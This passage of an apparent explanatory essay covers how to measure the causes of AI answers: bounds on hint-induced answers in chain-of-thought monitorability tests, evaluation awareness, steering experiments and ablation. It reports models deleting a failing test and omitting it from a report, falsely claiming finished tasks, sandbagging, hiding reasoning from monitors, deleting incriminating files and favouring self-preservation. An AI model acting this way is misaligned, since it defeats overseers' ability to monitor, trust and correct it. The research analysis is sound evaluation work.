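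Other tests in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* use more natural influences, such as adding a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case. The suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, some of which involve no planted influence. Across the suite, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

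### How many answers the hint caused

The 43% figure is the lower end of a range. Each hinted run has a second potential outcome, the answer the model would have given without the hint. If the hint only moves the model towards the target, the 40 target answers that occur without the hint would also occur with it, and the hint causes the other 30. But a hint can also turn the model away from the target, perhaps because the suggestion looks like a trick. The table shows the two extremes that fit the data.

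| Answers in 100 runs | Hint never turns the model away | Hint turns the model away as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Target with or without the hint | 40 | 10 |
| Target only with the hint | 30 | 60 |
| Target only without the hint | 0 | 30 |
| Target in neither case | 30 | 0 |

Both columns have 70 target answers with the hint and 40 without it. The hint therefore caused between 30 and 60 of those 70 answers (43% to 86%).

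Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the general formula. They define the probability of necessity, PN, as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. If the experimenter decides who gets the cause, and the outcome has rate p₁ with it and a lower rate p₀ without it, then

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

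These bounds are sharp, so more data from the same two arms cannot narrow them. Getting a single value requires assuming monotonicity, which means that the cause never prevents the outcome in any individual case. PN then equals the lower bound. Guan and colleagues use "monotonicity" for a weaker condition, that the hint raises the rate of target answers on average. The hint could still have the opposite effect in individual runs, so R remains a lower bound, as they describe it.

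The stronger assumption is doubtful for hints. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) gave small language models the correct answer to school maths problems as a hint. One model, before any further training, got 55.5% right without the hint and 30.7% with it, so the hint must have turned a right answer into a wrong one on at least 24.8% of the problems. A hint that helps on average could still make some right answers wrong.

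The lower bound also equals 1 − p₀/p₁, which matters in lawsuits over harmful exposures. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible only if exposure more than doubled the risk, because the exposure then more probably than not caused the harm. They call this test conservative. In the hint example, the rate rises only by a factor of 1.75, which would fail that test, yet the hint may have caused 86% of the target answers.

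Extra information about the cases can narrow the range. Suppose the 100 runs in each arm were split evenly between two questions. On the first, the model gave the target answer in all 50 runs with the hint and 40 of the 50 without it. On the second, it gave the target answer in 20 runs with the hint and none without it. Applying the bounds to each question separately shows that the hint caused exactly 10 target answers on the first and 20 on the second, or 30 of the 70 given with the hint. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops methods for tightening the bounds with partial knowledge of the causal structure.

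People also use "caused by the hint" in a looser sense. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model guesses among four options and picks the hinted one 25% of the time without the hint. With the hint, the model follows it 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it gives the hinted answer 85% of the time. They attribute 80/85 of those answers, or 94%, to the hint. This exceeds Tian and Pearl's upper bound of 0.75/0.85, or 88%, because in some runs where the model followed the hint, it would have guessed the same answer without it. If that is true of a quarter of those runs, the hint made a difference in only 60 of every 85 runs that gave the hinted answer, or 71%.

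The 71% figure is the relevant one for judging what the system would have done without the hint. A monitor that reads the reasoning is better able to detect the looser kind of influence. It can show that the model relied on what the professor said, but not what the model would have answered otherwise.

### What a full score can hide

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, define causal recall as the share of hint-caused target answers that the monitor flags. They prove that the score from Guan and colleagues is the highest causal recall consistent with the data, and they derive the lowest. If f is the share of hinted target answers that the monitor flags, then

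max(0, (f + R − 1) / R) ≤ causal recall ≤ min(1, f / R)

A monitor that flags 30 of the 70 target answers gets a full score of 1, but its causal recall could be zero, because all 30 flags might be on the 40 answers that would have occurred anyway. If it flags 56, the 14 it misses are at worst all among the 30 that the hint caused, so its causal recall is at least 16/30, or 53%. The lower and upper limits on causal recall are equal only if the monitor flags all of the hinted target answers, if it flags none of them, or if the model never gives the target answer without the hint. This is a good reason to follow Guan and colleagues' advice to use open-ended questions, where a model rarely reaches the target by chance. Fu and colleagues report that an OpenAI research note of October 2026 contains equivalent bounds, derived independently.

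The score can also rise when the monitor has not improved. Suppose the monitor flags 60% of hinted target answers both before and after a change to the model, but R falls from 0.8 to 0.6 because the model relies less on the hint. The score rises from 0.75 to 1, while the lower limit on causal recall falls from 0.50 to 0.33. Fu and colleagues observed a similar split in one test on logic questions. After they trained a small Qwen model, a version of the score based on the upper limit rose by 12.45 points, while the version based on the lower limit fell by 6.22.

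That training was meant to make models' reasoning easier to monitor. Fu and colleagues tried three training methods on three open models and tested each trained model with three monitors. Averaged over twelve tasks, the upper version of the score rose in all 27 combinations of method, model and monitor, and the lower version rose in 26. The largest gain was for Mistral Small, whose upper score rose from 45.76 to 76.28 and lower score from 36.55 to 61.60.

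The models clearly learned to write about the hint, but it is less clear that they learned to report its effect correctly. Reinforcement learning, one of the methods, gives a reward of 4 when the model reaches the target answer and its reasoning credits the hint, −2 when only one of these happens, and 0 when neither does. The reward doesn't depend on what the model would have answered without the hint, so a model could earn the top reward by crediting the hint every time it gives the target answer. This would expose every induced answer and raise both limits. It would also misdescribe the answers that were not induced, which neither version of the score penalises.

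The reward also creates an incentive for the model to follow hints more often, including hints that encourage deception. Fu and colleagues say that higher scores don't establish higher causal recall or more faithful reasoning.

### Hints that only seem to work

If a hint has no effect on a question, there are no induced answers for a monitor to find, and the score is meaningless. Guan and colleagues at first dropped every question whose estimated effect was zero or negative, but this keeps many questions where the hint does nothing. Suppose the model gives the target answer 40% of the time both with and without the hint, and each condition is run 30 times. The difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 30), or 0.13. Nearly half of such questions will appear to have a positive effect, averaging about 10 percentage points. A monitor that correctly flags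 nothing on these questions scores zero on them.

One remedy is to keep only questions whose estimated effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error, but this selects for lucky results if researchers calculate the score from the same runs. In the example, a question where the hint does nothing passes only if chance produces an apparent effect of about 25 points, so any such question that passes looks like one where the hint works well.

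Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, replaced their original rule with a two-stage filter. They randomly split the 30 runs in each arm, using 18 to decide whether a question qualifies and the other 12 to calculate the score, so a lucky result in the first group doesn't affect the second. They still require a positive effect in the second group, which reintroduces a little of the bias, but only about 1 in 100 questions where the hint does nothing would pass both stages.

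The filter changed the interpretation of one worrying result from a test for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. In this test, the researchers tell the model that it won't be deployed if it shows dangerous knowledge, and supply a wrong answer it could give. Late in one training run, the monitoring score on this test fell, but by then the average effect of the prompt had also fallen towards zero. The model was getting questions wrong without sandbagging, often with a different wrong answer from the one supplied, so the lower score didn't show that it had learned to hide sandbagging. Under the new filter, fewer than 10% of the questions qualified from about step 600 onwards, so Guan and colleagues no longer report a score for that period.

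However, the filter also removes questions where the hint has a real effect. The question in the main example has true rates of 0.70 and 0.40, a difference of 30 percentage points, but would pass the first stage only about half the time. The questions that remain are mostly those where the hint has a very strong effect, just as the filter in ReplayRCA kept mostly failures that were almost certain to recur. Different questions also qualify for different models, so two models' scores may not be comparable.

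### Labelling single answers

Even 30 runs per arm give only a rate for each question. To label a single answer as induced or not, Ferreira and colleagues have the model choose the most probable next piece of text at every step, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. They can then observe both potential outcomes by running each question once with the hint and once without it. They label the hinted answer as induced if the hint changed it to the target.

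The hints are correct answers because a model rarely arrives at a particular wrong answer on its own. If the hint were wrong, a monitor could spot nearly every induced answer just by checking whether it matched the hint. With a correct hint, the model would have given many of the matching answers anyway, and the monitor has to distinguish those from the ones the hint induced.

A label of "induced" or "not induced" based on a deterministic run may not describe the model as people use it. Suppose a model chooses between two answers in a single step. If a hint raises the probability of the target answer from 5% to 49%, the other answer is still more probable, so the label is "not induced". If a hint raises the probability from 49% to 51%, the label is "induced". A user who samples the model's answers at random would see a large effect in the first case and almost none in the second. A change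 as small as the second might also come from the extra words in the prompt rather than from what they suggest. A null control that replaces the hint with an irrelevant sentence would help to check this.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, applied the same kind of label to an AI agent. The agent retrieves a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) and decides whether to accept it. The retrieved text contains an injected instruction to accept, which is absent from an otherwise identical control run. An acceptance counts as induced if the agent rejected the same request in the control run. Oldfield and colleagues exclude rejections in the run with the injection, so the monitor has to distinguish induced acceptances from those that would have happened anyway. Guan and colleagues' penalty leaves out this distinction.

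The agent's task is very short and ends in a one-token decision with no written reasoning. Oldfield and colleagues call it a toy test. A longer task would be harder to match with a control run, for the same reasons that it is hard to restore an agent from a saved point.

Oldfield and colleagues compared monitors that read activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. Some monitors had access to the activations from the original run. Others had only the activations from the same model rereading the transcript after the researchers had reworded it, changed its format or added a note that it was a replay. Access to the original run helped in every setting, but it raised the AUC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. In one set of results covering four models, the AUC was 0.96 to 0.98 with the original activations and 0.95 to 0.97 with the best substitute.

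Both kinds of monitor could usually detect an induced answer from a single run because they had been trained on examples labelled with the help of control runs. Without that training, the AUC was only 0.64 to 0.80. A much simpler measure, how strongly the model preferred one of its two possible answers, reached 0.92 to 0.96 on the same tests, presumably because a hint is more likely to determine the answer when the choice is close. A monitor might therefore do well by detecting how close the choice was, without detecting the hint's role. But on cases where rewording the input changed the label, the original activations gave a larger advantage and the simple measure did less well.

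Ferreira and colleagues also found that activations were the most consistently reliable source. On maths problems, monitors that read the written reasoning could do equally well, because the calculation sometimes led to a different number from the one given as the answer. The reasoning was less revealing on questions about everyday knowledge, since several plausible arguments can support the same answer.

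### Causes that nobody planted

A poor score on planted hints is a bad sign, because a monitor that misses an influence it was told to look for is unlikely to find one nobody has named. A good score is weaker evidence, because Guan and colleagues give the monitor the hint and ask whether it mattered. In ordinary use, the cause could be any sentence in a long prompt, or something the model learned in training. Someone who suspects a particular sentence can remove it and rerun the model, but the monitor first has to give them a reason to suspect it.

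Monitors can be worse at detecting a familiar kind of hint in unfamiliar material. Ferreira and colleagues trained monitors on one set of questions and tested them on another, using the same kind of hint in both. Performance largely held up when both sets were maths problems but fell when both were everyday-knowledge questions. The researchers had also trained the monitored models to exploit hints, which may have made the models' reliance on hints unusually easy to recognise.

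Some of Guan and colleagues' other tests are closer to ordinary use because the monitor doesn't know what the model was told. In one, a model receives a snapshot of OpenAI's code and an instruction to sabotage it while doing a normal task, and the monitor looks for any credible sign of sabotage. Models that were easier to monitor on harmless tests also tended to be easier to monitor for misbehaviour, which Guan and colleagues see as some support for using the harmless tests as a guide. But sabotage is a behaviour, so a monitor can detect it without knowing what caused it.

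A model may also have a reason to hide what caused its answer. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) instructed models not to mention the hint that drove their answers. These models pass text through the same layers an adjustable number of times. On logic questions, one model's score under this instruction fell from 77.9% with four passes to 41.8% with eight. Three of the eight tasks showed this kind of decline, and the others showed little change or a different pattern. Because each question was run only four times, the results may include some questions where the hint had no effect. Fu and colleagues did not test whether the gains from their training persist under such instructions.

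Other causes don't appear in the reasoning because the model doesn't need to reason about them. In one of Guan and colleagues' tests, models whose tools had failed sometimes claimed to have finished the task. Some of these lies did not show up in the reasoning, probably because saying that a task is done takes no planning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) demonstrates that monitoring can also fail on harder tasks, where the model has to write out its steps to succeed.

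This problem may grow as models improve. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better base models can solve more problems without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. They expect models to become harder to monitor in this way. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model already scores lower than earlier models on the company's standard monitorability tests.

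## Safety tests that a model recognises as tests

A safety test can influence a model in a way that nobody planned if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. This can produce an anticipation effect much like the Hawthorne effect in hospitals, so a test score may reflect only how the model behaves when it expects a grader. The model may behave better than it would in real use or, as *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out, it may behave worse because it infers that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

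To correct a score for this, researchers need to know which runs the model recognised as tests, and how it would have behaved in those runs if it hadn't.

### Measuring recognition

The most common measure is how often a model mentions, in its reasoning or its reply, that it is in a test. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a range of invented scenarios, and the model mentioned testing in 16.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5 reports this result and one from Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, which found unambiguous references to testing at a rate of 58%, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. The rate depends heavily on the scenario, and was 10%, over 80% and 100% in three of Anthropic's own sets of tests.

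A safety test can be useless if the model often says it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for this reason. A low rate of such statements isn't reassuring either, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Another method is to ask the model directly. For EvalDetectBench, Li and colleagues collected 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model reads each record and answers up to five questions, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. The record's score is the share of answers that indicate a test. Across 12 models, the AUC for separating tests from real use ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest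 in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

Asking about tests may make a model more inclined to answer "test". This doesn't affect the AUC if it happens equally for both kinds of record, because the AUC depends only on how the records rank. But the method also assumes that models answer honestly, which Li and colleagues did not check. Writing style also affects the scores. In a separate experiment with six models, the identity of the model that had written a real-use record explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, and all six rated the records from Claude Opus 4.5 most like real use. The differences persisted after other models regenerated the last few messages, so a deployment simulation that regenerates replies may keep traces of the older model.

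A model can mention tests more often without getting better at recognising them, and the reverse. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests far more often than earlier models, but the UK institute found it no better than they were at identifying tests when asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern for Claude Opus 4.6. Asked after an interaction, it identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Its rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, which on its own would have suggested that awareness had fallen.

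Researchers can also look for unstated recognition in a model's activations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a tool that translates activations into short texts. The researchers applied it just before each of the model's replies in automated safety tests, leaving out tests that openly mentioned evaluation. They found signs that the model recognised the test in 7.6% of replies, most of which did not mention it, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. As a control, they applied the tool to about 2,700 replies from Anthropic staff's ordinary coding work and found signs in 7 (roughly 0.3%). The tool therefore rarely raises false alarms on routine coding, though it might do so more often in real situations as dramatic as the tests.

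A model that recognises it is being graded doesn't necessarily behave better. In one training task, Mythos Preview had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention the deletion in its report. The text that the tool produced from the model's activations during the deletion included worry about a penalty for deleting tests. Anthropic did not check whether these internal references to grading affected what the model did, and reading activations can't show whether they did.

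Heidari and colleagues found a similar gap in six open models. They built a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, from pairs of prompts about talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. At the best layer of each model, the probe separated test questions from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7. But its score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention being in a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in most of the models a random direction predicted this just as well. The probe may also have detected other differences between the test questions and the real conversations, such as topic and format.

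### Steering against recognition

Steering lets researchers change the recognition itself. They find a direction in the model's activations that seems to represent being in a test, and push the activations the other way while the model runs. In the simplest version, they give the model two matched prompts, one of which describes an assistant undergoing testing and the other an assistant in an ordinary conversation, and subtract:

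v = activation on the test prompt − activation on the matched prompt

steered activation = original activation − α × v

The number α sets the strength. If it is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense.

Anthropic tried 14 directions on Sonnet 4.5. Four came from pairs of prompts, and the other ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, each of which responds to a recognisable kind of text. Four of those ten features had become more active on safety tests during the model's training, including one for fake or suspicious content. For comparison, the researchers also steered against ten random features at the same strength.

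The main test had 100 invented scenarios that tempt an agent to do something unethical for its own benefit. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test more than 80% of the time and never took a misaligned action. Steering against any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often, and some directions also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8 or 9% of scenarios. Steering with the random features reduced the mentions less and led to no misaligned actions. Even the highest rate was lower than the older Sonnet 4's rate without steering, which was about 11%.

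The effect was smaller in other tests. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised misaligned actions from none to one or a few, which is too few to rule out chance. On scenarios about financial crime, the number stayed at zero. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to steering, and steering in some directions raised its rate of misaligned actions above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness probably accounts for some of the improvement during training, but not all of it. That seems a fair reading, although it relies on steering affecting both versions in the same way.

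Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an experiment with different controls. The researchers derived four test-related vectors from contrasting prompts, and control vectors from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. They scaled the vectors to a common size and set α at a tenth of the average size of the model's activations, roughly the most the model could take without producing odd output. These controls are better than those in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, where the random features matched the selected features in size but not the four vectors derived from prompts, whose sizes varied.

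Only one of the four vectors, the contrast between testing and conversation, clearly raised misaligned behaviour in the automated safety tests. The increase was mostly in cooperation with harmful requests from users and harmful instructions from the developer who had set the model up. The steered model behaved worse than unsteered Opus 4.5 but better than unsteered Sonnet 4.5. In separate tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misaligned behaviour stayed near zero.

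For Mythos Preview, the researchers used three new vectors. The first contrasts prompts in which an agent does or doesn't recognise a test, the second contrasts prompts in which someone does or doesn't monitor its outputs, and the third contrasts prompts in which it does or doesn't behave differently when observed. Steering against each vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour, again mainly cooperation with misuse. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The rate of misaligned behaviour stayed below that of the unsteered Opus 4.6, though the experiment used an early version of Mythos Preview. The third vector is hard to interpret because its prompts differ in how an agent behaves as well as in what it notices.

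In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Lost awareness or damage from steering

A model steered to suppress its awareness of a test may not behave as it would if it were simply unaware of the test. Steering is a second intervention, and it may impair the model or remove something else along with the awareness.

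In one of the Sonnet 4.5 examples, the model plays an assistant at a company that has been leaking proprietary techniques to students. It reads in company emails that a compliance scan is coming, and that it could delete the incriminating files first without leaving a record. Without steering, the model refuses and doesn't mention a test. When the researchers steer against the contrast between testing and conversation, it does its routine work and then deletes the files. This could mean the model had refused because it was aware of the test without saying so. But the steered model doesn't discuss the decision to delete the files, which is unusual for misaligned runs on such scenarios. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have pushed it to take every available action without weighing the ethics, or made it reason less well.

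Control vectors deal with part of this. If a random vector leaves misaligned actions at 0 in 100 and a test-related vector of the same size raises them to 8 in 100, then the vector's direction matters, not only its size. That still doesn't show that lost awareness caused the increase, because a vector can affect more than its label suggests. A feature for fake or suspicious content might help a model notice fraud as well as tests. Anthropic raises a similar possibility for Opus 4.6, whose awareness of tests may be part of how it recognises attempts at misuse. If so, it would also be suspicious of real users with bad intentions, and the steered score would overstate how often it helps them.

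There is some evidence against general damage. Steering did not significantly change Opus 4.6's accuracy on two sets of questions about laboratory biology. The Sonnet 4.5 experiments also excluded garbled transcripts. But a model can keep its fluency and factual knowledge while losing some of its judgement, and neither check would detect that.

Steering may also leave some of the awareness in place, which would make the effect of awareness look too small. On the blackmail test, steering nearly stopped Opus 4.6 from mentioning that it was in a test. The researchers also applied an activation oracle, another tool that describes activations in words, to 50 random points in each run. Signs of awareness were less common than without steering, but still frequent. The near-zero blackmail rate under steering therefore doesn't show how the model would behave if it were unaware of the test.

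The remaining awareness may be lower than this measure suggests, because a run counted as aware if the oracle's description of even one of the 50 points indicated awareness. If the oracle wrongly reported awareness at 2% of points, with independent errors, it would flag 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, of the runs in which the model was completely unaware.

If we knew how much awareness the steering had removed, we could correct for the rest. Suppose that without steering the model recognises every test and never misbehaves, and that steering removes recognition in half of the runs and raises the rate of misaligned actions to 8% of all runs. If steering affects behaviour only by removing awareness, all of those actions come from the unaware half, so an unaware model would misbehave in 16% of runs. This is the instrumental-variable reasoning from the bail studies, with steering in place of the judge.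 It fails if steering affects behaviour in any other way, and we don't know whether it does.

Some evidence involves no steering, so damage from steering can't explain it. Anthropic's researchers ran the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 ten times on each of the 100 scenarios. Among runs that did not mention a test, the activity of the four features that had grown during training predicted better than chance whether the model would behave well. The prediction was weak, and a correlation doesn't show that the features caused the behaviour. Still, the correlation agrees with the steering results, which makes some effect of unstated awareness more plausible.

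### Steering that lowers a score in both directions

If awareness of being tested makes a model behave better, reducing that awareness should increase bad behaviour, and strengthening the awareness should decrease such behaviour. A simple check on a steering experiment is to steer in both directions. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) did so in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, a study of whether models favour their own survival.

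The benchmark asks a model to choose between keeping a deployed AI system and switching to a slightly better replacement. The model answers each of 1,000 scenarios twice, once in the role of the deployed system and once in the role of the replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which it recommends keeping the deployed system in the first role and switching to the replacement in the second.

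| Steering | Qwen3-30B-Thinking | Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 56.7% |
| Against awareness | 22.4% | 56.2% |
| Towards awareness | 27.0% | 39.9% |

The Qwen model's rate fell under steering in both directions, so a change in awareness can't easily explain both results. Noise may explain the falls. The unsteered rate had a standard deviation of 14.9 percentage points across five runs, so the standard error of its average is 14.9 / √5, or about 6.7 points. The falls of 10.8 and 6.2 points are about 1.6 and 0.9 times that standard error, before counting the noise in the steered results. Migliarini and colleagues urge caution for this reason.

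Another possible explanation is that steering damaged the model. A model that flipped a coin in each role would keep the old system in the first and switch in the second in 25% of scenarios (0.5 × 0.5). If steering in either direction made the Qwen model's choices more random, its rate would fall from 33.2% towards 25%, and both steered rates are close to 25%. Impairing a model can lower its rate. When the researchers stored a small Llama model's weights with much less precision in the same study, its rate fell from 66.2% to about 42%. This does not prove that steering damaged the Qwen model, but a researcher who had steered only towards awareness would have seen the rate fall to 27.0% and might have taken that as evidence that awareness restrains self-preservation.

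The Nemotron results fit the awareness explanation better. Steering towards awareness lowered the rate by almost 17 points and raised the share of outputs with phrases about being in a test from 0.8% to 5.2%. Steering against awareness had no effect, perhaps because there was so little to remove. But the fall in the rate was also towards 25%, and without a control vector we can't tell what equally strong steering in an unrelated direction would have done.

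Suppressing awareness didn't raise the self-preservation rate in either model, so Migliarini and colleagues conclude that awareness wasn't hiding a higher rate. That seems reasonable for Nemotron, whose results were stable, but the Qwen results are too noisy to support much of a conclusion.

### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Steering would be easier to judge with a model whose response to a test is already known. Donnelly and colleagues built one by training the open model Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognises a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. Researchers call a model built to have a particular property a model organism, after the animals biologists study.

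The training began with more than 160,000 invented documents about the X100 series, a fictional family of AI models that add § when they believe someone is evaluating them. A system prompt then identifies the model as an X100. Further training on edited examples removed most of the model's written reasoning about tests but kept the symbol. An observer who knows the rule can therefore see in each run whether the model has treated the prompt as a test.

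Donnelly and colleagues then steered the model in both directions, using a vector from contrasting prompts. The table shows how often § appeared for six sets of prompts. The last column is for an unsteered model that was told in a sentence of its instructions that the interaction is not an evaluation.

| Prompts | No steering | Steered towards "test" | Steered towards "real use" | Told it is not a test |
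|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 90.6% | 0.1% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9% | 100.0% | 79.1% | 0.5% |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.2% | 62.6% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| EvalAwareBench (tests of awareness) | 11.7% | 56.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

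Steering passes the two-way check here because, on most of the sets, the symbol became more common in one direction and less common in the other, which general damage wouldn't produce. But steering towards real use worked least well where the model was most certain it was being tested. On the exam questions, § still appeared 90.6% of the time with steering, while a single sentence in the instructions almost eliminated it. In an ordinary model with no symbol to count, researchers might have assumed that the same steering had removed the model's awareness of being tested.

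Researchers can also use the symbol to check tools meant to detect unstated awareness. Donnelly and colleagues tested probes, activation oracles and a method called the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes more likely. They built all of these on the original Qwen model, so that none could learn what the symbol meant, and used them to predict whether it would appear. The best probe had a median AUC of 0.66 across four sets of prompts, the best oracle 0.63 and the best version of the lens 0.72. These results are poor, given that the model's recognition of tests depends on fairly obvious cues.

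The vector that steered best was no better than chance as a detector, with a median AUC of 0.485 at the point where the tools generally worked best. A vector can therefore change whether a model recognises a test without being useful for measuring that recognition. This makes the experiments on ordinary models harder to interpret, because a low reading from a tool after steering is weak evidence that the awareness has gone. It is also a reason to be less sure how much awareness remained in Opus 4.6, although Anthropic used a different oracle on a different model.

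A trained marker, such as the § used by Donnelly and colleagues, can reveal only the behaviour that researchers trained into the model. Their model responds mainly to prompts that look like exam questions. The original Qwen model also mentioned tests when the intent behind a request looked suspicious, but the marker did not track those mentions. This second kind of awareness matters more in safety testing. The marker also almost never appeared in scenarios where the model acts as an agent. In the set about blackmail and sabotage, it appeared in only 0.4% of runs, even when the instructions stated that the model was under evaluation. Those scenarios resemble the ones in which Anthropic steered its models.

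Donnelly and colleagues describe an earlier model, by Hua and colleagues, with a more artificial trigger. Hua and colleagues trained it to add type hints, an optional kind of annotation in Python code, during evaluations, and to treat any interaction with a certain fictional company as an evaluation. When steered towards deployment, the model added fewer type hints. This confirms that steering can reduce a behaviour that depends on recognising a test, at least when researchers have recently trained that behaviour into the model with a clear trigger.

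A normally trained model's good behaviour may depend on test awareness in a less orderly way. The model may refuse to commit blackmail partly because it suspects a test and partly for reasons that would hold anyway, and other parts of the network may compensate when steering removes one of those reasons. Nobody knows in advance how such a model would behave if it didn't suspect a test. Researchers have good reason to distrust a steering method that fails on a model for which that answer is known. Even if the method succeeds there, its result on an ordinary model still depends on assuming that the ordinary model's awareness works in a similar way.

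### How far behaviour in tests limits behaviour elsewhere

Even a perfect record of behaviour in tests would leave open what the same agent will do in a different environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that the agent's choices are guided by a world model, an internal picture of what leads to what, and derives bounds on what the agent will do in an environment where nobody has observed it. These bounds are a theoretical limit on prediction from behaviour alone, so a narrower prediction requires further assumptions or examining the agent's internals.

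A simplified example shows where such bounds come from. Suppose an agent chooses between following a rule and breaking it, and picks the option it expects to score higher on a scale from 0 to 1. We know how it values outcomes, and its expectations match what happens in tests. The network is slow in 90% of test runs and will always be slow in the new environment. If we average over all test runs and count the fast ones as zero, following the rule scores 0.7 and breaking it scores 0.3.

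The tests don't show what the agent expects would have happened if the network had also been slow in the other 10% of runs. Those runs could add between 0 and 0.1 to either action's expected payoff. Following the rule therefore leads by at least 0.7 − (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.3, so we can predict that the agent will follow it. If the network had been slow in only half of the test runs, and the two averages were 0.4 and 0.2, the other half could add as much as 0.5 to either. The lead could then be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.7, so we couldn't predict the agent's choice.

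The width of the range depends on how often the tests included the new condition, much as the range for a monitor's log depends on the share of blocked runs. Suppose the condition is that the agent believes nobody is testing it. If the agent recognises every test, that condition never occurs in the data, and the lead could be anything from −1 to 1. More tests of the same kind would not narrow this range. Tests that the agent mistakes for real use would narrow it, as would records of real use, provided someone can tell which runs those are.

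## Removing parts of a neural network and editing its reasoning

Behaviour alone leaves many questions unanswered, so interpretability researchers study how neural networks produce their outputs. They usually find out what a component does by changing it. For a single step of calculation, they can run the same network on the same text with and without the component, so they observe both potential outcomes. But removing a component may change how the rest of the network works, and then the comparison shows how the network responds to the removal rather than what the component normally does.

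### Ablation and activation patching

A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and favours words with higher scores. It calculates the scores in a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, with several heads that bring in information from earlier words, and an MLP, which processes the result. Every part adds its output to a running total, and the model turns the final total into scores. Researchers can therefore work out how much each part's own output raises or lowers a word's score, which they call the part's direct effect.

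They can also change the part and see what happens to the score. The usual method, activation patching, has four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the score of the word it predicts.
2. Run it on a different prompt and save the output of the component under study.
3. Run it on the first prompt again, but overwrite that component's output with the saved one. Later components then calculate as usual from the altered total.
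4. Compare the new score with the first one.

In an ablation, researchers replace a component's output with a value meant to carry no relevant information. This can be zeros, the component's average output, or its output on an unrelated prompt. The last method is called resample ablation.

Suppose a model completes "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" with "baseball", and three components affect the score of that word. The figures in this table are invented.

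| Component | Original run | A removed, others held fixed | A removed, others free to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Score of "baseball" | 1.7 | −0.3 | 1.1 |

A's direct effect is 2.0, the drop between the first two columns. An ordinary ablation produces the last column, where the score drops by only 0.6 because B adds more and C subtracts less. Someone who judged A by the ablation alone would estimate its contribution at less than a third of its value in the original run.

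### Self-repair after an ablation

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model. They removed one layer at a time while running the model on 1,209 prompts about facts. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more. Late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the favoured word also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score, as in the example. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against inferring from a weak ablation effect that a component is unimportant.

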